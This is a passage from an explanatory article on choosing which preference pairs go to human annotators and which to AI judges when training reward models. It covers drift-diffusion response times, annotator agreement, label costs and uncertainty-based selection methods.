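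The predictor didn't train on the judge's answers, so similar pairs would still have to go to the judge. Xu and colleagues suggest using the answers as training data and sending the most uncertain pairs to people. They chose SNGP because it needs only one model and one pass per pair. They didn't compare it with an ensemble, so the results don't show whether five predictors would have found the errors more efficiently.

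### Close pairs take people longer

Like the AI judge, people need more time for difficult pairs. Psychologists usually explain this with the drift-diffusion model, which *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) calls the dominant model of choice and response time. In this model, a person adds up noisy evidence while deciding. The total drifts towards the better option, and the person answers when it reaches the limit for one of the options.

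*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) sets the speed of the drift equal to the reward gap g. If the limits are +½ and −½, the probability of choosing the first item is σ(g), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the average decision time is

tanh(g/2) / (2g)

Deciding takes longest when the gap is zero. A pair with a gap of 1 takes 92% as long to decide as a tie, a gap of 3 takes 60% and a gap of 5 takes 39%. The formula leaves out reading time, which can take up most of the total. If reading takes 45 seconds and deciding a tie takes 12, a pair with a gap of 3 takes 52 seconds in total, compared with 57 for a tie.

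This formula uses the person's own reward gap, not the predictor's. A Swahili speaker would translate "kichwa" immediately, even if the predictor gives each translation 50%. Choosing between the two thank-you notes would take longer. Selecting by ensemble disagreement should therefore find more questions that people can answer quickly than selecting by a small reward gap, because it avoids pairs to which every member gives similar rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on response times, cites evidence that these times often correlate with the reward differences learned from people's choices, but it doesn't compare selection methods.

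Close pairs also get noisier answers. In Jung and colleagues' study, annotators agreed less on the pairs that the AI judges had left to people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a set of reward models, reports that even trained annotators regularly met pairs on which they couldn't confidently choose. Asking three people instead of one triples the price, but if each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 65% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time.

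The gap between two predicted rewards doesn't always show which pairs people find hard. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive and grouped the pairs by how far apart a language model had scored them. Two people agreed 58% of the time when the gap was small, 52% when it was medium and 58% when it was large.

Comparisons of selection methods should count the time people spend labeling as well as the number of labels they provide. If a method needs 15% fewer labels but each label takes 20% longer, total labeling time rises by 2%.

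Better tools can make hard pairs easier to label. In the Skywork project, people working without AI tools matched carefully verified labels 81% of the time on objective tasks and 76% on the rest. Labels from AI models guided by human annotations matched 87% and 77% of the time, and adding similar examples that people had already judged raised the rates to 93% and 84%.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

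An AI label can cost a hundredth as much as a human one, so many projects could use AI for most pairs and people for the rest. Combining the two sources without selecting the pairs doesn't seem to help. Banerjee and colleagues spent $13,000 on various mixtures, with 95% to 99% of it going to human labels. Almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. When they trained a Llama model to summarise, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, while the best results were 72% with only AI labels and 59% with only human labels. An AI model judged the results, which may have favoured the AI labels.

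Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues instead direct people to the labels that are most likely to be wrong:

1. Have a language model label every pair, and train a reward model on those labels.
2. Rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label.
3. Keep the labels with strong agreement, and reverse those with strong disagreement.
4. Ask people about pairs just above the reversed ones, where the reward model disagrees less strongly.
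5. Train a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, then repeat from step 2.

This method relies on a single predictor, but it uses the reward gap differently from ADPO. If the AI label favours item A but the reward model scores item B moderately higher, a person checks the pair. ADPO would miss this conflict because it has no separate AI label for comparison.

With GPT-4o as the first labeller, the method raised accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data from 74.7% to 89.6%, using human labels for 6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with random selection on the first dataset and 5.3 times as large on the second. Models trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than models trained entirely on human labels.

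In an example with 100,000 pairs, having people label every pair at $1.30 each would cost $130,000. Having them label only 6% would cost $7,800, and AI labels for all the pairs at a cent each would add $1,000. Repeated training would increase the cost of this mixed approach, but probably not enough to make it more expensive than human labels alone.

These accuracy figures may be too high for ordinary human data. Banerjee and colleagues cite a finding that annotators agreed only 63% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data, so a predictor shouldn't be able to match individual answers 90% of the time. The test labels were probably more consistent than those annotators' answers. The improvement also came partly from how the labels were weighted and filtered, in addition to the choice of pairs. When Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues stopped giving human labels extra weight and stopped leaving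 out doubtful AI labels, accuracy after five rounds on the first dataset fell from 87.7% to 75.8%.

An alternative is to estimate how much evidence there is about each item. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, treats an AI judge's prediction as if it were a certain number of human answers. For a preference pair, the combined estimate would be

(λq + k) / (λ + n)

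where q is the judge's predicted preference for the first item, λ is the number of answers that prediction is worth, and k of the n people asked so far chose the first item. Suppose the judge predicts 70% and its prediction is worth five answers. If two out of five people choose the first item, the estimate falls to 55%. Another pair might also have an estimate of 55% but be based on 100 answers. The total uncertainty is the same for both, but a new answer would change the first estimate much more.

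Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. When the system sent a tenth of the items to people, choosing them by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest human labels did about as well, because the judge was about equally reliable on all the items and the number of labels already showed where evidence was lacking.

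The judge's stated confidence was unreliable. In a second experiment, the judge predicted the results of dice rolls from written descriptions. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no useful information, and 15 when the description was informative enough to make the judge's predictions almost exactly right. Requesting labels where stated confidence was low did no better than requesting them at random.
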